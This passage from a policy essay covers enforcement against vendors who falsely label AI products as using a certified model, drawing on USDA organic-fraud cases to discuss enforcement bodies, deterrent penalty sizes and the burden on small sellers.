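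The cloud company could also run a cheaper model even if Briefdesk's purchases are correct. If the cloud company pays Tern-2's developer for each token, the auditor can repeat the comparison one step up the chain. If it pays a flat fee, or if anyone can download the model for free, there are no purchases to compare, so attestation by secure hardware is the better check. Comparing quantities also can't detect whether someone has fine-tuned or compressed a model, just as it couldn't detect Constant's sprayed fields.

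### Who should act

Several bodies can act against a seller that uses an AI label fraudulently, with very different powers:

| Who | Strongest powers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme owner | Suspends the label within a day; sues over the certification mark | Cannot search offices or fine strangers; may lose a paying customer |
| Competitor | Sues for false advertising; knows normal prices and costs | Lawsuits are expensive, and it may want to harm a rival |
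| Consumer regulator | Demands documents; obtains orders and, in some cases, fines | Takes few cases; often has weaker powers over sales to businesses |
| Public buyer | Withholds payment, ends the contract, excludes the seller from tenders | Protects mainly its own purchases |
| Prosecutor | Searches, forfeiture, prison | Must prove intent; slow |

The scheme owner should usually act first, because it needs the least proof. According to USDA's *Oversight of Organic Imports* (2017), the organic programme needed "clear, compelling, and legally-defensible evidence" against a particular party before it could take enforcement action. In 2018 it was still exploring whether it could get the power to hold suspect goods. Under a licence like Tern-2's, a private scheme can suspend a label as soon as it has good reason for suspicion.

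Competitors and buyers are often the first to notice a fraud. Bobbe spoke for farmers who were losing money to cheap imports, and Perdue's staff asked for documents the seller couldn't supply.

Public buyers could do more than they usually do to detect and deter label fraud. A hospital authority that spends millions on summarising software can require the billing check in its contract, a term few small clinics could negotiate. In the United States, the False Claims Act lets the federal government recover three times its loss from a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment. A vendor that won a federal contract with a false label could face a suit under the Act.

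Regulators are most useful when a vendor has misled many customers and ignores the scheme owner. The scheme owner should refer large, deliberate frauds to prosecutors. They don't need a law about AI labels, because wire fraud, the offence Constant pleaded guilty to, can also cover lies about software. They do need evidence that the vendor knew the truth, so the scheme owner should save the original invoices, messages and model outputs before it confronts the vendor.

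### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a vendor can gain $300,000 by misusing a label and has a 10% chance of being caught. If it cares only about money, fraud stops paying when the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

0.10 × penalty > $300,000, so penalty > $3 million.

The penalty here means everything the vendor loses if caught, including any of the gain it has to repay. Merely repaying the $300,000 would leave fraud very profitable, because the vendor would keep the money nine times out of ten. Better detection reduces the penalty needed:

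| Chance of being caught | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5% | $6 million |
| 10% | $3 million |
| 30% | $1 million |
| 60% | $500,000 |

The chance of being caught must cover the whole length of the fraud, not just one year. A seller with a 10% chance of being caught each year has about a 52% chance of being caught within seven years, roughly the length of Constant's scheme.

USDA's letter to Beyaz Agro threatened a civil penalty of $11,000 per violation if it continued to sell goods as organic. The false label added $4 million to the value of one cargo, more than 360 times that penalty. Losing certification hurts a company only if it wants to stay in the organic market. The organic rules also bar people responsibly connected with a company whose certification is revoked from being certified for five years. An AI scheme should copy this rule, or the owners of a banned vendor can return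 under a new name.

Constant faced much heavier penalties. He was sentenced to prison and agreed to forfeit $128 million. That is close to the value of the false sales, so the forfeiture alone would not have been enough to deter him if he had expected only a 10% chance of being caught. Prison gives people who would treat a fine as a business cost another reason not to commit fraud.

A scheme owner can't rely on writing a $3 million fine into its licence. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce contract penalties that are out of proportion to the harm, and a small vendor would go bankrupt long before it paid. Once a fine exceeds what the vendor owns, increasing it adds little deterrence. The scheme owner can deter more fraud by making detection more likely, for instance by running the billing check every month. It can also require a dishonest vendor to refund its customers, publish the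 finding, and refer the case to bodies that can impose fines.

Very large penalties also frighten honest companies. If 1% of honest label holders were wrongly fined $3 million, the expected cost to an honest company of holding a label would be $30,000. The severest penalties should therefore require proof that the company knew its claim was false.

### The burden on small honest sellers

USDA expected the organic rule to cost each type of affected business less than 1% of its annual revenue. For a newly certified broker, it estimated $2,000 for certification, 40 hours to write the first compliance plan, and 30 hours a year after that. Small farms complained that writing fraud prevention plans would burden them disproportionately, so USDA allowed simpler plans for simpler businesses. Producers below the $5,000 threshold can stay uncertified, but they must keep records and can't use the organic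 seal.

An AI scheme could offer small vendors a similar choice. A vendor that makes only a component claim in plain text would keep its invoices in case of a complaint but face no routine audit. A vendor that displays the seal would authorise the cloud company to send the vendor's monthly totals to the certification body. This should take a few minutes to set up, and the vendor would not have to disclose its prices or its customers' documents.

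Exempting vendors from audits because their sales are low would work less well for AI than for food. A vendor with $5,000 in sales might have a product that summarises notes about thousands of patients, so the scheme should base any exemption on how the product is used.

Small vendors are also more likely to fail an audit through poor bookkeeping. When the quantities don't match, the certification body should give the vendor ten working days to explain. Meanwhile, it can run an identity test on the live product and suspend the label at once if the test also points to a different model.
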